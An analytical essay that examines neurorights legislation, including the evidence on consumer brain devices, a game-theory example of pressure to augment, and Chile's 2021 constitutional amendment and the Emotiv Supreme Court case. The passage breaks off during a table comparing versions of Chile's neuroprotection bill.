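# Neurorights legislation as an early case of governing cognitive augmentation

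## Cognitive augmentation, competitive pressure and the origin of neurorights

Neurorights are rights that protect the brain and mind from misuse of neurotechnology. Some are in force, but many are only proposals. Neurotechnology covers devices and software that measure or change the activity of the nervous system, from a headband that picks up electrical signals through the scalp to an electrode implanted in the brain. Scholars gave the idea its present form in 2017. Chile added similar protections to its constitution in 2021, and several US states have since passed laws on data from the nervous system. In November 2025, UNESCO adopted a non-binding Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology.

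Most of this rule-making concerns privacy. But the same devices may also make cognitive augmentation possible, which means raising a healthy person's mental performance with a device, drug or software. (Many authors call this "enhancement".) The neurorights laws are among the first to touch on that possibility. They are a useful early case for asking whether law can ease the pressure to augment one's mind just to keep up with others, and whether rules for brain devices can affect augmentation through artificial intelligence (AI), which often needs no brain device.

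### What neurotechnology does for a healthy user

A consumer who wants to read her own brain activity will most likely buy an electroencephalography (EEG) headband, which records the brain's electrical activity through sensors on the scalp. Muse, a widely used model, has two sensors on the forehead and two behind the ears. It sends the signal to a phone app, which sorts it into active, neutral and calm states and plays sounds, such as ocean waves, that change with the state. The wearer uses the sound to try to return to a calm state, a practice psychologists call neurofeedback. The headband doesn't stimulate the brain, so any improvement has to come from what the wearer learns to do.

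Implants read brain activity at a higher resolution, but they require surgery. In *AI as IA*, Erler and Müller (2025) list scarring, bleeding, infection and brain damage among the risks, and describe brain-computer interfaces (devices that connect a brain directly to a computer) as primarily therapeutic. People with paralysis have used them to control tablets, wheelchairs and robotic limbs by thought. Elon Musk's company Neuralink has announced the larger ambition of augmenting human thinking by linking it to AI. But almost all the evidence on healthy users comes from devices that stay outside the skull.

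Stimulators act on the brain directly. In transcranial direct current stimulation (tDCS), electrodes on the scalp pass a weak current through the tissue beneath, usually one or two milliamperes for ten to thirty minutes. The current changes how excitable the neurons are, and researchers hope this makes mental practice during stimulation more effective than practice alone.

Researchers usually report gains from cognitive augmentation as Hedges' g, the difference between the average scores of the treated and control groups, measured in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is moderate. At 0.2, about 58% of the treated group score above the control group's average, compared with 50% if the treatment had no effect.

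The most recent synthesis on tDCS, *Transcranial direct current stimulation combined with cognitive training for working memory* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), pooled 23 randomised trials in healthy adults. Each trial compared training with real stimulation to equivalent training with a sham device, and measured working memory, the ability to hold information in mind for a short time and work on it. The pooled effect of real stimulation was 0.19 (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 0.32). The gain was 0.42 on tasks that people had practised and 0.13 on tasks they had not, and the interval for unpractised tasks included zero. The difference between these two gains was not statistically significant, so the trials do not prove that the benefit is limited to practised tasks, though that is the most natural reading. Whether it is limited in this way matters for anyone who wants augmentation and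 not just a better score on one exercise. Only one of the 40 sets of results that the reviewers rated for bias was low risk, which also calls for some caution.

The evidence for consumer headbands is weaker still, although Muse reports more than 500,000 users. Treves, Bajwa and colleagues (2025), in *Consumer-Grade Neurofeedback With Mindfulness Meditation*, combined 16 randomised controlled trials with 763 participants and five smaller experiments in which the same people tried both conditions. Most control groups meditated with an ordinary app, so the comparison is a fair test of what the headband adds. Psychological distress fell slightly (effect size 0.16). Cognition did not improve, as the estimate from seven trials was 0.07, well within the range of chance. Wearers also did not learn to shift the brain signals that the devices target. Treves and colleagues suggest that any remaining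 benefit may come from "neurosuggestion", a placebo effect of impressive equipment.

Other results are more favourable. Liu and Li (2026), in *Sorting the mind*, pooled 30 studies of stimulation of the vagus nerve through the skin of the ear and found an overall gain of 0.41, although the figure for working memory and attention was again only 0.19. In *Improving Selective Attention in Healthy Adults Through SMR Neurofeedback* (2026), a laboratory experiment with a sham control, healthy adults got better at following speech against background noise over successive training sessions. The largest effects come from sport, where *The effects of biofeedback training on athletes' mental health and performance* (2025), a meta-analysis, puts the cognitive benefit of neurofeedback at 0.81 standard deviations. Its estimate for attentional control, however, ranges from almost nothing (0.03) to a very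 large effect (1.39). Many people also never learn to change their own brain activity in laboratory neurofeedback, which *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the relationships between real-time neurofeedback training parameters* (2025) calls the "neurofeedback inefficacy problem".

A healthy buyer in 2026 can therefore expect little cognitive benefit. Stimulation combined with practice brings a small gain, mostly on the practised task, and a meditation headband brings no measurable cognitive gain. Some laboratory protocols may do better. The people who first called for neurorights knew that the devices of their day were crude, and wrote with later ones in mind.

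### Two lists of rights

The argument for rights over one's own mind began in the early 2000s under the name of cognitive liberty. *On Neurorights* (2021), Marcello Ienca's history of the subject, credits Boire, who came to it from the debate on brain imaging and mind reading, and Sententia, who came to it from the debate on cognitive enhancement. Augmentation was therefore part of the subject from the beginning. The legal scholar Christoph Bublitz later divided cognitive liberty into two principles: people may use neurotechnology to alter their own mental states, and nobody may force it on them.

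The word "neurorights" entered academic discussion through two publications in 2017. In *Towards new human rights in the age of neuroscience and neurotechnology*, which appeared in April 2017, Ienca and Andorno proposed four rights. They took the first, cognitive liberty, from Bublitz, but expressly confined themselves to the right to refuse coercive uses of neurotechnology and left aside the right to use it. Mental privacy would protect information that a device records from the brain, including signals that the person neither controls nor notices. Mental integrity would protect against harm from unauthorised interference. A violation would require that somebody gain direct access to neural signals and manipulate them, do so without informed consent, and cause physical or psychological harm. Psychological continuity would protect a person's sense of being the same person from changes that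 others make without consent.

Ienca and Andorno also answered an objection that critics have raised against neurorights ever since, "rights inflation". If people call everything desirable a human right, the term loses its force. Ienca and Andorno accepted this danger but held that their four rights pass tests adopted from the literature on human rights. Under these tests, a new right should protect an important social value, add something to existing law, stand a good chance of wide international agreement, and be precise enough for people to know who owes what to whom.

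The other text, *Four ethical priorities for neurotechnologies and AI* (Yuste and Goering, 2017), appeared in *Nature* that November. It sets out the recommendations of a group of neuroscientists, doctors, ethicists and AI engineers, including representatives of Google and the start-up Kernel, who had met at Columbia University in May. The recommendations cover four areas of concern: privacy and consent, agency and identity, augmentation, and bias. The essay does not yet list five rights, and it uses the word "neurorights" only for the protection of identity and agency, which the group wanted to see in international treaties.

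The list of five neurorights came later. Its fullest early statement is *It's Time for Neuro-Rights* (Yuste, Genser and Herrmann, 2021), written by a neuroscientist, a human rights lawyer and a law student. The table compares this list with Ienca and Andorno's. The rows match only roughly because the two groups divided the rights differently.

| What the right concerns | Ienca and Andorno | Yuste and colleagues |
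|---|---|---|
| Access to the contents of the mind | Mental privacy | Mental privacy |
| Freedom to decide | Cognitive liberty, as a right to refuse coercive use | Agency: freedom of thought and free will |
| Harmful interference with the brain | Mental integrity | Part of the right to identity |
| Remaining the same person | Psychological continuity | Identity |
| Access to augmentation | No equivalent | Fair access to mental augmentation |
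| Prejudice in algorithms | No equivalent | Protection from algorithmic bias |

Only the list of five addresses who gets access to augmentation. Yuste and colleagues define fair access as a just distribution of the benefits when neurotechnology improves sensory and mental capacity. Do, Badillo and colleagues (2024), in *Privacy and the Rise of "Neurorights" in Latin America*, make the stronger claim that neurotechnology for enhancement should be accessible to everyone. These are different demands, and the definition does not settle which of them a state would owe. In *Chilean neurorights legislation and its relevance for mental health* (2023), Cornejo-Plaza, a legal scholar in Chile, counts fair access and protection from bias among the most controversial neurorights.

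The contrast between the lists is arguably too sharp. *A Latin American perspective on neurodiplomacy* (2023) holds that cognitive liberty should in principle include equal access to ethically acceptable neurotechnologies. That is a reasonable extension of Bublitz's wider concept, but Ienca and Andorno did not propose it, since they set aside the positive side of the liberty.

### The warning of 2017

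The *Nature* essay's short passage on augmentation covers more than the later right does. Yuste and Goering observe that people often face prejudice when their bodies or brains work differently from most. They warn that pressure to adopt devices that greatly expand endurance or mental capacity is likely to change social norms, raise problems of equitable access and create new forms of discrimination. They also find it easy to imagine "an augmentation arms race". Staff at two US research agencies, one military and one for intelligence, had discussed plans to give soldiers and analysts enhanced mental abilities.

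They asked for international and national guidelines that would limit which augmenting neurotechnologies people may use and in which settings, much as countries were then doing for human gene editing. They wanted strict regulation of military uses and said any moratorium should be global and under a UN-led commission. They warned that banning technologies outright "could simply push them underground", and admitted that any line would be blurry because it is hard to predict which technologies will do harm.

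Augmentation raises two separate worries. The first is that unequal access will leave some people behind. Martineau, in *Experts Call for Ethics Rules to Protect Privacy, Free Will*, Columbia University's announcement of the essay, describes the arms race this way, as a contest between people with superhuman intelligence and everyone else. The second is pressure to augment, which can affect even people who have access and would rather not use it. Between 2017 and 2021 the proposal moved from limits on augmentation to fair access to it, so the list of rights still addresses inequality but no longer includes the limits that addressed pressure.

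Competitive pressure here means the push to adopt a technology because non-users would fall behind those who use it, even if nobody orders its use. *Yes, we can! But should we?* (Fekete, 2026) considers how this would affect someone who would rather stay as they are. If rivals can buy concentration or emotional resilience, refusing has consequences at school and at work, and the choice remains "voluntary in law while becoming expensive in practice". The question is then not only who has the money for a device, but also who can refuse one without being left behind. Fekete is chief science officer of a neurotechnology company and favours pursuing such technology, which makes the concession more telling.

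### Two workers and one prize

A small invented example shows how the pressure works. It is an illustration, and its numbers do not come from any study.

Two equally good workers compete for a promotion worth 100 to either of them. Each has a 50% chance, so each can expect 50 on average. Then a device comes on the market. Its price, health risks and loss of privacy together subtract 20 from the user's payoff. If only one worker uses it, that worker's chance rises to 80% and the other's falls to 20%. If both use it, each has a 50% chance again.

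A worker whose colleague does not use the device can expect 50 without it and 60 with it (80 less the cost of 20). If her colleague uses it, she can expect 20 without it and 30 with it. She gains 10 by adopting it whatever he does, and he reasons in the same way. Both therefore adopt it, their chances return to 50%, and each ends up with 30 instead of 50. Neither was forced or deceived, and neither can do better by stopping alone. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

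Four kinds of rule might help, and they correspond fairly closely to the proposals made from 2017 onward. The table shows the result of each. The last two rows cover changes to the device itself, for reasons explained below.

| Situation | Gain to a worker from adopting | What each ends with |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 10 | 30 |
| Privacy rule that cuts the cost to 10 | 20 | 40 |
| Subsidy of 10 per user | 20 | 40 |
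| Ban on employers requiring the device | 10 | 30 |
| Expected penalty of 15 for use | minus 5 | 50 |
| Device also adds 25 of real output, no penalty | 35 | 55 |
| The same device under an effective ban | none | 50 |

Suppose that a privacy rule, of the kind the right to mental privacy requires, stops the manufacturer from selling the user's brain data and so lowers the cost of the device from 20 to 10. Both workers are better off than before, with 40 instead of 30. But the gain from adopting the device doubles from 10 to 20. A worker who hesitated because of her privacy now has less reason to hesitate, so the race is harder to stay out of even though it is less harmful.

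Subsidised access, the natural way to carry out a right to fair access, has the same effect on the two workers as the privacy rule. But the privacy rule removes a loss, whereas the subsidy moves it to the taxpayer, who pays 10 for each worker. The subsidy also removes an inequality that the example has so far left out. If only one worker could afford the device, that worker would end with 60 and the other with 20. Access for both closes this gap of 40 by bringing the second worker into the competition.

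A ban on employers requiring the device comes close to the right to refuse that Ienca and Andorno propose. Such requirements are realistic. Erler and Müller report trials of attention-monitoring headbands in Chinese schools and interest in monitoring employees' brain activity to raise productivity, and they discuss whether an employer's order to wear a headset would differ from compulsory training. A ban would protect workers from such an order, but it would not affect the example, where the employer gives no order and promotes the better performer without asking how the performance came about.

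A penalty for use comes closest to the limits that the *Nature* group asked for. It deters use when the expected penalty (the fine multiplied by the chance of getting caught) exceeds the gain of 10 from adopting. If the fine is 60 and one user in four is caught, the expected penalty is 15, so both workers do better to leave the device alone and are back at 50. If workers hide their use and only one in ten is caught, the expected penalty falls to 6 and the race resumes. The rules also interact, because an expected penalty of 15 is no longer enough once the privacy rule has raised the gain from adopting to 20.

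In the example so far, the device only gives its user an advantage over somebody else. Many forms of augmentation would also raise output, because a worker who concentrates better gets more done. Suppose each user produces 25 of additional real output and keeps its value. When both workers adopt the device, each ends with 55, which is the expected 50 from the promotion plus 25, minus the device's cost of 20. An effective ban would therefore leave each of them 5 worse off. If the employer kept the extra output, each worker would again end with 30, so the workers' outcome depends on who receives the benefit as well as on whether there is one.

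A worker adopts a device whenever w + v is greater than c, where w is the value of the better chance of winning, v is the real output and c is the cost. If both workers adopt, they are better off only when v alone is greater than c. Competitive pressure therefore does harm when c is greater than v but less than w + v. To judge whether a device falls in that range, a regulator needs evidence on v, which is thin for present neurotechnology.

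The measured gains give some idea of w. If scores follow a bell curve and the higher score wins the prize, a user would need an advantage of about 1.2 standard deviations to win 80% of the time, as in the example. The 0.19 that Wang and colleagues found for stimulation with training would win about 55% of the time. That is worth 5 on a prize of 100, far less than the cost of 20, so a sensible worker would decline. Even the 0.81 from the studies of athletes would barely cover the cost. This is a rough calculation, since no promotion depends on a working memory test, but it suggests that present devices exert little pressure when the stakes are ordinary. When the prize is 1,000, as it might be for a decisive examination, the same small advantage is worth more than 50. Mistaken belief can also increase the pressure, because people act on the gain they expect. Headbands that do not improve cognition,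 for example, are popular.

### Three forms of AI-mediated augmentation

The example would be the same however the device worked and whether or not it touched the brain. This matters because AI can contribute to augmentation in three ways, and a rule for neurotechnology will address some of them better than others.

In the form closest to existing neurotechnology, AI is part of the device. Software already interprets the signals from headbands and implants, and it can also control stimulation. *Personalized home based neurostimulation via AI optimization augments sustained attention* (Cohen Kadosh, Ciobotaru and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which people used stimulators at home and an algorithm set the strength of the current. The algorithm used each person's head circumference and starting score on a task modelled on air traffic control. After each session it updated its estimate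 of which current suits which kind of person and used that estimate for the next setting, so later users benefited from data on earlier ones. The researchers then compared this method with a fixed current and with sham stimulation in a new group of participants. There was no significant effect across the whole group (p = 0.77). The personalised current did better than both alternatives among participants with low starting scores, but made no significant difference among those with high scores.

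The team concludes that such stimulation might narrow mental gaps between people. If so, there would be less reason to fear a widening divide. But the benefit appeared in one subgroup after a null result overall, so others need to replicate it, and the team's affiliations include a neurotechnology company. In *Feasibility and Effectiveness of Personalized Home‐Based Neurostimulation for Teachers Experiencing Work‐Related Rumination*, Ciobotaru, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) have since developed a similar algorithm with 67 British schoolteachers who could not stop brooding over their work. That study aimed to relieve the brooding rather than raise performance, but it shows how easily such equipment reaches working life.

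AI can also infer mental states without reading the brain. Such conclusions, for instance a focus score, are inferred mental data whether or not they come from neural data. In 2017, Yuste and Goering gave two examples: typing patterns could allow earlier diagnosis of Parkinson's disease, and smartphone movement records might show early cognitive decline in Alzheimer's disease. They added that neural data from willing people, combined with large amounts of ordinary data, could support "good enough" conclusions about people who had refused to share theirs. Inference becomes augmentation when the user receives the result. Erler and Müller say that a brain-computer interface augments attention even if it only alerts its wearer to a lapse. A program that detected the same lapse from typing or eye movements would augment attention in the same way without using any neural data that a law could protect.

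The remaining form is the AI assistant, which needs no sensor. Whether it augments the person at all is disputable. On the usual view, a calculator gives its user the right answer without making her better at arithmetic. Erler and Müller therefore distinguish enhancement, which changes how a person functions, from the wider category of "intellectual augmentation", which also includes tools that improve decisions from outside. They take seriously the worry that people who hand over their reasoning will lose the ability to do it. Fekete similarly argues that access to another intelligence does not by itself extend one's own.

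The distinction matters a good deal for what happens to a person's abilities, but much less for competitive pressure. An employer who promotes the author of the better report seldom asks how much of the thinking happened in the author's head. A worker whose colleague uses an AI assistant faces the same kind of choice as one whose colleague wears a stimulator, and she probably has less reason to refuse, since the assistant requires neither surgery nor electrodes.

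## Chile's constitutional amendment and the Emotiv judgment

In October 2021 Chile became the first country to protect brain activity in its constitution. The amendment, Law 21.383, added two sentences to the article on the right to life and to physical and mental integrity. In August 2023 the Supreme Court applied them in a case about an EEG headset that the American company Emotiv sells to consumers. The case is the first test of what protection a constitutional neuroright gives users of such a device.

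### From the senators' motion to the adopted text

The idea reached Chile through the Congreso del Futuro, a yearly science festival that the Senate organises. Rafael Yuste, co-author of the 2017 *Nature* essay, spoke there several times. Zaror Miralles, Bordachar Benoit and Trigo Kramcsák trace the whole basis of the reform to that short essay. On 7 October 2020 five senators from across the political spectrum (Guido Girardi, Carolina Goic, Francisco Chahuán, Juan Antonio Coloma and Alfonso De Urresti) introduced the amendment as bill (Boletín) 13.827-19.

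*Historia de la Ley N° 21.383* (Biblioteca del Congreso Nacional de Chile, 2024), the official record of the amendment's passage through the Senate, includes the senators' explanatory text. They set out Yuste's five neurorights, including equitable access to cognitive augmentation, and asked who would be able to raise their brain capacity and how society would cope with people made artificially more intelligent. The article they proposed provided that no authority or individual may "increase, decrease or disturb" a person's physical and mental integrity by technological means without due consent. Only a statute could limit this right or set the requirements for consent. The article did not address who would have access to augmentation or how society would cope with its effects.

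The word "increase" brings augmentation into the article itself. Under this version, an employer who made a worker wear a brain stimulator without her consent would arguably have breached the constitution. The draft was therefore close to the right to refuse that Ienca and Andorno had proposed, and it did nothing for people who wanted augmentation but could not afford it.

The Senate's committee on future challenges and science came close to addressing competitive pressure several times. Girardi, its chair, worried that once a company sold a device for raising mental capacity, everyone would end up wanting one and society could not stop the process. He also rejected a view he attributed to Silicon Valley, that the brain is too slow to compete with AI and people must connect it to the cloud to survive. Andrés Varela, a lawyer and university pro-rector, asked what would guarantee free consent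 where one side has power over the other, as in police work or employment. María Teresa Muñoz, a vice-rector for research, pointed out that the draft would allow a person's integrity to be disturbed as long as the person consented. Both objections apply to competitive pressure, since a worker who gives in to it has still consented.

Yuste told the committee in late 2020 that no neurotechnology product then on sale gave cause for concern. Girardi made stronger claims in the Senate in April 2021, saying that neurotechnologies could read a person's unconscious and insert an invented life history that the brain could not tell from its own. No evidence on consumer devices supports Girardi's claims, and this matters when interpreting the near-unanimous votes.

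The committee approved the motion in principle by five votes to none, and the Senate did so on 16 December 2020 with 37 votes. The motion needed 29, two-thirds of the 43 sitting members. Only José Miguel Insulza hesitated, abstaining at first. Francisco Huenchumilla voted in favour but said that the constitution already protected mental integrity, that courts in other countries adapt old provisions to new conditions, and that the committee ought to hear constitutional lawyers. Insulza said this expressed his own doubts, and changed his vote to yes.

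Three proposals to amend the text followed in January 2021. President Sebastián Piñera wanted a general principle that science and technology serve people and respect their integrity, with no mention of the brain. Coloma wanted to define integrity as protection against alterations caused by medical interventions. Girardi's proposal, by far the strictest, would have created a right to "cerebral inviolability" and allowed neural activity to be accessed or recorded only with consent and in cases provided by law. Read literally, this would have outlawed consumer EEG headsets, even for willing buyers, until Congress passed a law permitting them.

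Advisers to the government and the senators merged the three proposals into a new text. Science minister Andrés Couve, a neuroscientist, had argued that the constitution should contain only the essentials and that the reform should not disturb other rights. The table shows how the treatment of consent and augmentation changed during the process.

| Version | Names brain activity | Contains its own consent rule | Addresses augmentation |
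|---|---|---|---|
| Senators' motion, October 2020 | No | Yes | Yes, forbids it without consent |
| President's proposal, January 2021 | No | No | No |
| Coloma's proposal, January 2021 | No | Yes, as in the motion | Yes, as in the motion |
| Girardi's proposal, January 2021 | Yes | Yes | Only as an intervention in neural activity |
| Senate text, April 2021 | Yes | No, leaves it to statute | No |
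| Adopted text, October 2021 | Yes | No, leaves it to statute | No |

The committee accepted the merged text by three votes to none, and the Senate passed it on 21 April 2021 with 39 votes. Girardi told the chamber that day that the Morningside Group, the scientists behind the *Nature* essay, had written the entire reform. The history kept by the Biblioteca del Congreso Nacional de Chile shows that Chilean officials and advisers wrote most of the text before the senators, though the group may have written all of the motion.

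The amendment changed again before adoption. A mixed committee, which Chile's Congress uses to settle differences between its two chambers, reported to the Senate in September 2021 (Senado de Chile, *Sesión 76ª, en martes 21 de septiembre de 2021*, 2021). The Chamber of Deputies gave final approval on 29 September, with 121 votes in favour and five abstentions (Marca Chile, *Chile passes law to protect “neuro-rights” or brain rights*, 2021). Piñera signed the law on 14 October, and the official gazette, Diario Oficial (2021), published it on 25 October.

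### What the clause requires

The adopted clause begins with the principle that "scientific and technological development shall be at the service of people", which covers all technology, including AI that never touches the brain. The breadth was deliberate. Lorena Donoso, who teaches law and technology at the University of Chile, had advised the committee against adding the word "mental" to the phrase on integrity, because judges might then conclude that the clause concerned neurorights alone. The principle does not define what serving people means, so supporters and opponents of augmentation could both appeal to it.

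Development must also respect "life and physical and mental integrity". Chile's constitution already guaranteed both in the first paragraph of the same provision (article 19, number 1), so these words apply an existing right to a new subject. The senators put the clause there partly because anyone who believes the provision has been violated can bring an action for protection, a fast procedure before a court of appeal. Paulina Ramos, a lawyer at a bioethics centre, had asked why they did not put it beside the right to privacy in number 4. Ciro Colombara, a lawyer who advised on the project, replied that a technology able to change what somebody thinks or wants threatens more than privacy.

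The second sentence requires Congress to regulate by statute the "requirements, conditions and restrictions" for using science and technology on people. The Senate's April text had only requirements and conditions. Adding "restrictions" gives a clearer constitutional basis to a law that limits use, including limits on augmenting devices in particular settings, which the *Nature* group had asked for in 2017. The senators had introduced a companion bill to set these rules alongside the amendment, but it was still pending when the Emotiv case reached the Supreme Court.

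The statute must "especially safeguard brain activity". This too is firmer than the April text, which required the law only to tend towards such protection. The duty extends to "the information that comes from it", which plainly includes an EEG recording. A focus score calculated from the recording should also count, since it too comes from brain activity. A score calculated from typing is more doubtful. All behaviour comes from the brain in some sense, but if that were enough, the clause would give special protection to nearly everything a person does, and "especially" would serve no purpose.

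The clause does not mention augmentation, fair access or pressure, and it does not use the word "neurorights". The drafters removed the original motion's ban on increasing a person's integrity without consent and added protection for data. The change suited the devices that Chileans could buy. A headset that only records does not obviously increase, decrease or disturb a person's integrity, so the original motion would have been an awkward basis for a case about one.

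### Girardi's headset

Girardi, by then a former senator, brought such a case himself. He bought an Insight headset from Emotiv's website and received it on 21 March 2022. The judgment in case 105065-2023 (Corte Suprema de Chile, 2023) describes the Insight as a wireless band with sensors that record the brain's electrical activity. According to the complaint, the device uses these recordings to obtain data on the wearer's gestures, movements, preferences, reaction times and cognitive activity.

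To use the headset, Girardi had to open an account in Emotiv's cloud and accept the company's terms. He then installed its software on his computer and accepted the terms again. He used the free licence rather than paying for the "PRO" version, so he could not export or import recordings of his own brain activity. But he found that Emotiv had stored all the recordings he made on its servers.

Girardi said this exposed him to risks including hacking, surveillance, commercial use and being identified from supposedly anonymous data. He also complained that Emotiv kept brain data for scientific and historical research after a user closed an account. He argued that this violated four constitutional guarantees (mental integrity, privacy, freedom of conscience and property) and Chile's data protection law. He asked the courts to make Emotiv change its privacy policy for Chilean users, stop selling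 the headset in Chile until it did, and delete his data.

Emotiv answered that Girardi had given express consent and could have withdrawn it at any time, but had never asked the company to delete anything. It argued that the risks were hypothetical and applied to any online service. It also said that the Insight was for self-tracking and field research and was not sold as a medical device. Emotiv said its research used only anonymised data, which Chilean law treats as statistics and exempts from data protection rules.

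Emotiv also accused Girardi of exploiting the procedure for other ends. The suit was certainly a test case, since Girardi had co-written a constitutional clause, then bought a device to which it might apply, accepted the terms and sued. Test cases are a normal way to find out what a new law means, but nobody had to show an actual injury in this one, so it provides little evidence about the harm that consumer headsets do. José M. Muñoz, who contributed to an amicus brief (a submission by a non-party) on Girardi's side, has since argued in *The Transmitter* for regulating neurodata by how companies use it rather than where it comes from.

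The Santiago Court of Appeals asked the authorities for their views. The Public Health Institute replied that the headset needed neither authorisation nor registration, and the Health Ministry agreed. The customs service replied that the device needed an import certificate and that it could not find one. On 24 May 2023 the court rejected Girardi's claim.

### What the Supreme Court decided

The Supreme Court reversed that decision on 9 August 2023. It kept the opening of the lower court's judgment but struck out its reasoning, from the fifth to the twenty-third recital (numbered step in the argument). The Supreme Court's own judgment is short, and some of its grounds are much stronger than others.

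The most precise of the court's findings does not depend on the amendment. Chile's law on scientific research involving human beings, Law 20.120, requires prior, express, free and informed consent. The participant must know the purpose, benefits and risks of the research, and must sign a record together with the director of the research and the director of the host institution. Researchers must ask for consent again if the terms change significantly. The court held that Emotiv's argument about anonymous statistics did not address this requirement. Before the company uses a customer's recordings for research, it needs that customer's specific consent to the research, and agreement to the terms of a product does not count.

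This standard is demanding because a click on a screen cannot produce a record with those three signatures. It is also open to challenge, because the court assumed that storing a customer's recordings and later studying them in anonymised form is research "on a human being" under the statute. The court did not examine how Emotiv anonymised the data or whether anyone could reverse the process.

The Corte Suprema de Chile invoked the amendment when it considered the device itself. It quoted the new clause in full, cited the senators' motion on the unpredictable effects of technology, and called the clause a direct mandate of protection. It also cited several international texts, including UNESCO's declaration on bioethics. From these sources, the court concluded that the state must take special care with technologies that reach parts of the person that were once entirely private, and that the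 competent authority must therefore examine such a device before anyone may sell or use it in the country.

The court's boldest and least secure step was to find that Emotiv had violated mental integrity and privacy by selling the Insight headset without all the relevant authorisations and without an assessment by the health authority. The authority had already said that the law required no authorisation for the Insight. The court reasoned that the technology raises problems the authority had not studied before, but did not find that the authority was mistaken about the health code. The only missing document the court identified was the customs certificate. It did not explain how a company could have obtained an assessment that the authority considered unnecessary.

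The court's orders were narrower than its reasoning. It upheld the claim "for the sole effect" that the Public Health Institute and the customs authority should evaluate the headset under their existing powers and ensure that its sale, use and data handling complied strictly with the applicable rules. The court also ordered Emotiv to delete everything it had stored in connection with Girardi's use of the device. That wording is broad enough to include any scores the software had calculated from his recordings. The court did not suspend sales or order a new privacy policy, although Girardi had asked for both.

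The judgment did not deal with the paid licence either. Deletion prevented Emotiv from using Girardi's recordings further but gave him no copy of them. It does not help someone who wants to use her own brain data, perhaps to check whether her concentration has improved.

The next table separates the parts of the outcome that depended on the amendment from those that older law could have supported. It omits consumer law because the court did not rely on any consumer statute.

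| Part of the outcome | Legal basis | Did it need the amendment? |
|---|---|---|
| Specific consent before research on a user's recordings | Law 20.120 on research | No |
| Missing customs certificate | Import rules for the device | No |
| Violation of privacy | Constitution, article 19, number 4 | No |
| Violation of mental integrity | Constitution, article 19, number 1 | Perhaps not, but the new clause supports it |
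| Official examination before sale | New clause, international texts and a general duty of care | Largely |
| Deletion of Girardi's data | The judgment names no specific provision | Unclear |

Yuste had told the Senate committee that consumer law gave buyers of brain-computer devices only minimal protection. Once Congress passed both the amendment and the companion bill, he said, sellers would have to meet medical standards of consent and privacy. The court achieved part of that result without the bill by applying the amendment together with an existing research statute.

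### Did Chile need a new right?

Critics of neurorights have long said that existing rights are enough. Bublitz, whose work on cognitive liberty Ienca and Andorno had built on, argued in 2022 that the list of five neurorights promotes rights inflation, treats the brain as more exceptional than it is, and fails the usual tests for a new human right. Versions of this objection came up in the Senate. Rabindranath Quinteros, who voted for the amendment, quoted a University of Valparaíso document according to which Chile faced "new threats to old human rights". He also mentioned critics who found it contradictory to give the brain constitutional protection when the state could not defend the fundamental rights already in the constitution.

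At a panel discussion reported in Digital Watch's *Main Topic 2*, Damien Eke argued that existing rules such as the EU's data protection regulation do not explicitly address neural data, and warned that questionable research moves to regions with weaker oversight. The legal researcher Petra Zandonella countered that the privacy rights in the European Convention on Human Rights are already broad enough, and that a separate right to mental privacy could create legal uncertainty.

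In *Sobre la conveniencia de incluir los neuroderechos en la Constitución*, López-Silva and Madrid (2021) asked whether Chile should put neurorights in the constitution or in an ordinary statute. The adopted amendment puts the principle in the constitution and leaves the content to later legislation.

The charge of rights inflation is less damaging to Chile's amendment than to the lists that inspired it. Yuste presented neurorights to the senators as new human rights, but the amendment they adopted extends an old right, to mental integrity, and instructs Congress to legislate. It doesn't state a new entitlement that a citizen can claim against anybody. The clause therefore leaves a great deal open, which was one of Insulza's concerns. In April 2021 he asked whether Congress had the knowledge to turn the amendment into a sensible law, but he voted for it.

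Supporters can reply that the amendment gave a court something specific to apply, and the Emotiv case partly supports them. Two health authorities had considered the headset an ordinary consumer product, and the lower court had dismissed the claim. Applying the new clause, the Supreme Court treated brain activity as requiring special care and sent the device back to the authorities. As Huenchumilla's argument implies, a judge could have derived the same duty from the old right to mental integrity, but less directly.

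The case also supports Zandonella's worry. After the judgment, a company that wants to sell an EEG headset in Chile knows that an authority should examine the device first, but not what the examiners should look for or what standard it must meet. Judging by this one case, the amendment drew official attention to a product that had escaped it, while the older research statute supplied the definite rule. The objection that existing law was sufficient therefore holds for Emotiv's use of customer data, but is weaker on whether anyone should have examined the headset before it went on sale.

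### A worker who would rather not wear one

An office worker in Santiago might see her colleagues start wearing Insight headsets to monitor their concentration. She might not want one but fear looking less committed without it.

If an employer orders a worker to wear a headset that records her brain data, the amendment helps her somewhat. It contains no express right to refuse, which was in the original motion but was dropped. She would have to argue that the order violates her mental integrity or her privacy. The Emotiv case shows that a court will enforce these rights against a private company, and will not treat a person's acceptance of standard terms as consent to every later use of her brain data. But Varela's question about consent between unequal parties remains open, since Girardi was a customer who was free not to use the headset.

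If nobody orders her to wear a headset, she has no obvious claim. Her colleagues don't violate her rights by using one, and neither does an employer who rewards the people who seem most focused. The judgment would give her more protection if she gave in and wore one. Emotiv would need her specific consent before using her recordings for research, and she could cite Girardi's case if she wanted them deleted. But like the privacy rule in the example of the two competing workers, these protections also give her less reason to keep refusing.

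Examination before sale could do more, depending on what the examiners assess. If they assessed only electrical safety and data handling, approval might make the headset more attractive. If they also assessed whether it improves concentration, and published the result, they could reduce the pressure on workers to use it. The trials of consumer neurofeedback headbands found no cognitive benefit, and a worker who knows that her colleagues are gaining nothing has less to fear from refusing. The Supreme Court did not ask for such an assessment. It left the scope of the evaluation to the authorities and allowed sales to continue in the meantime.

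Her position is even weaker if her colleagues use an AI assistant instead. The constitutional principle that technology should serve people covers the assistant, but the special duty to protect brain activity does not, because the assistant doesn't record any. In both situations, the part of the amendment most likely to help her is the power to restrict use, but only if Congress passes a law that exercises it.

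## Chile's neuroprotection bill and fair access to augmentation

The amendment's companion bill, Boletín 13.828-19, would exercise this power. Under the Senate's version, a health agency would have to register every neurotechnology before people could use it, and the state would have a duty concerning access to the benefits. The bill has been before Congress since 7 October 2020, and more than six years later there is no sign that it has become law.

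### What the Senate changed

The bill as introduced had ten articles in three parts, which covered general provisions, protection of mental integrity and privacy, and the development of research (Reche Tello, 2021, *Nuevos derechos frente a la neurotecnología*). The Senate's text has fifteen articles. Marzuca Abumohor (2023) reprints that text and follows the committee's debate in *Neuroderecho*, a University of Chile law thesis. The thesis supervisor, Lorena Donoso, advised the committee.

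| Subject | Introduced text | Senate's text |
|---|---|---|
| Neurotechnology | Non-pharmacological devices, methods or instruments with a direct or indirect connection to the nervous system | Devices or instruments with a connection to the central nervous system, for reading, recording or modifying brain activity |
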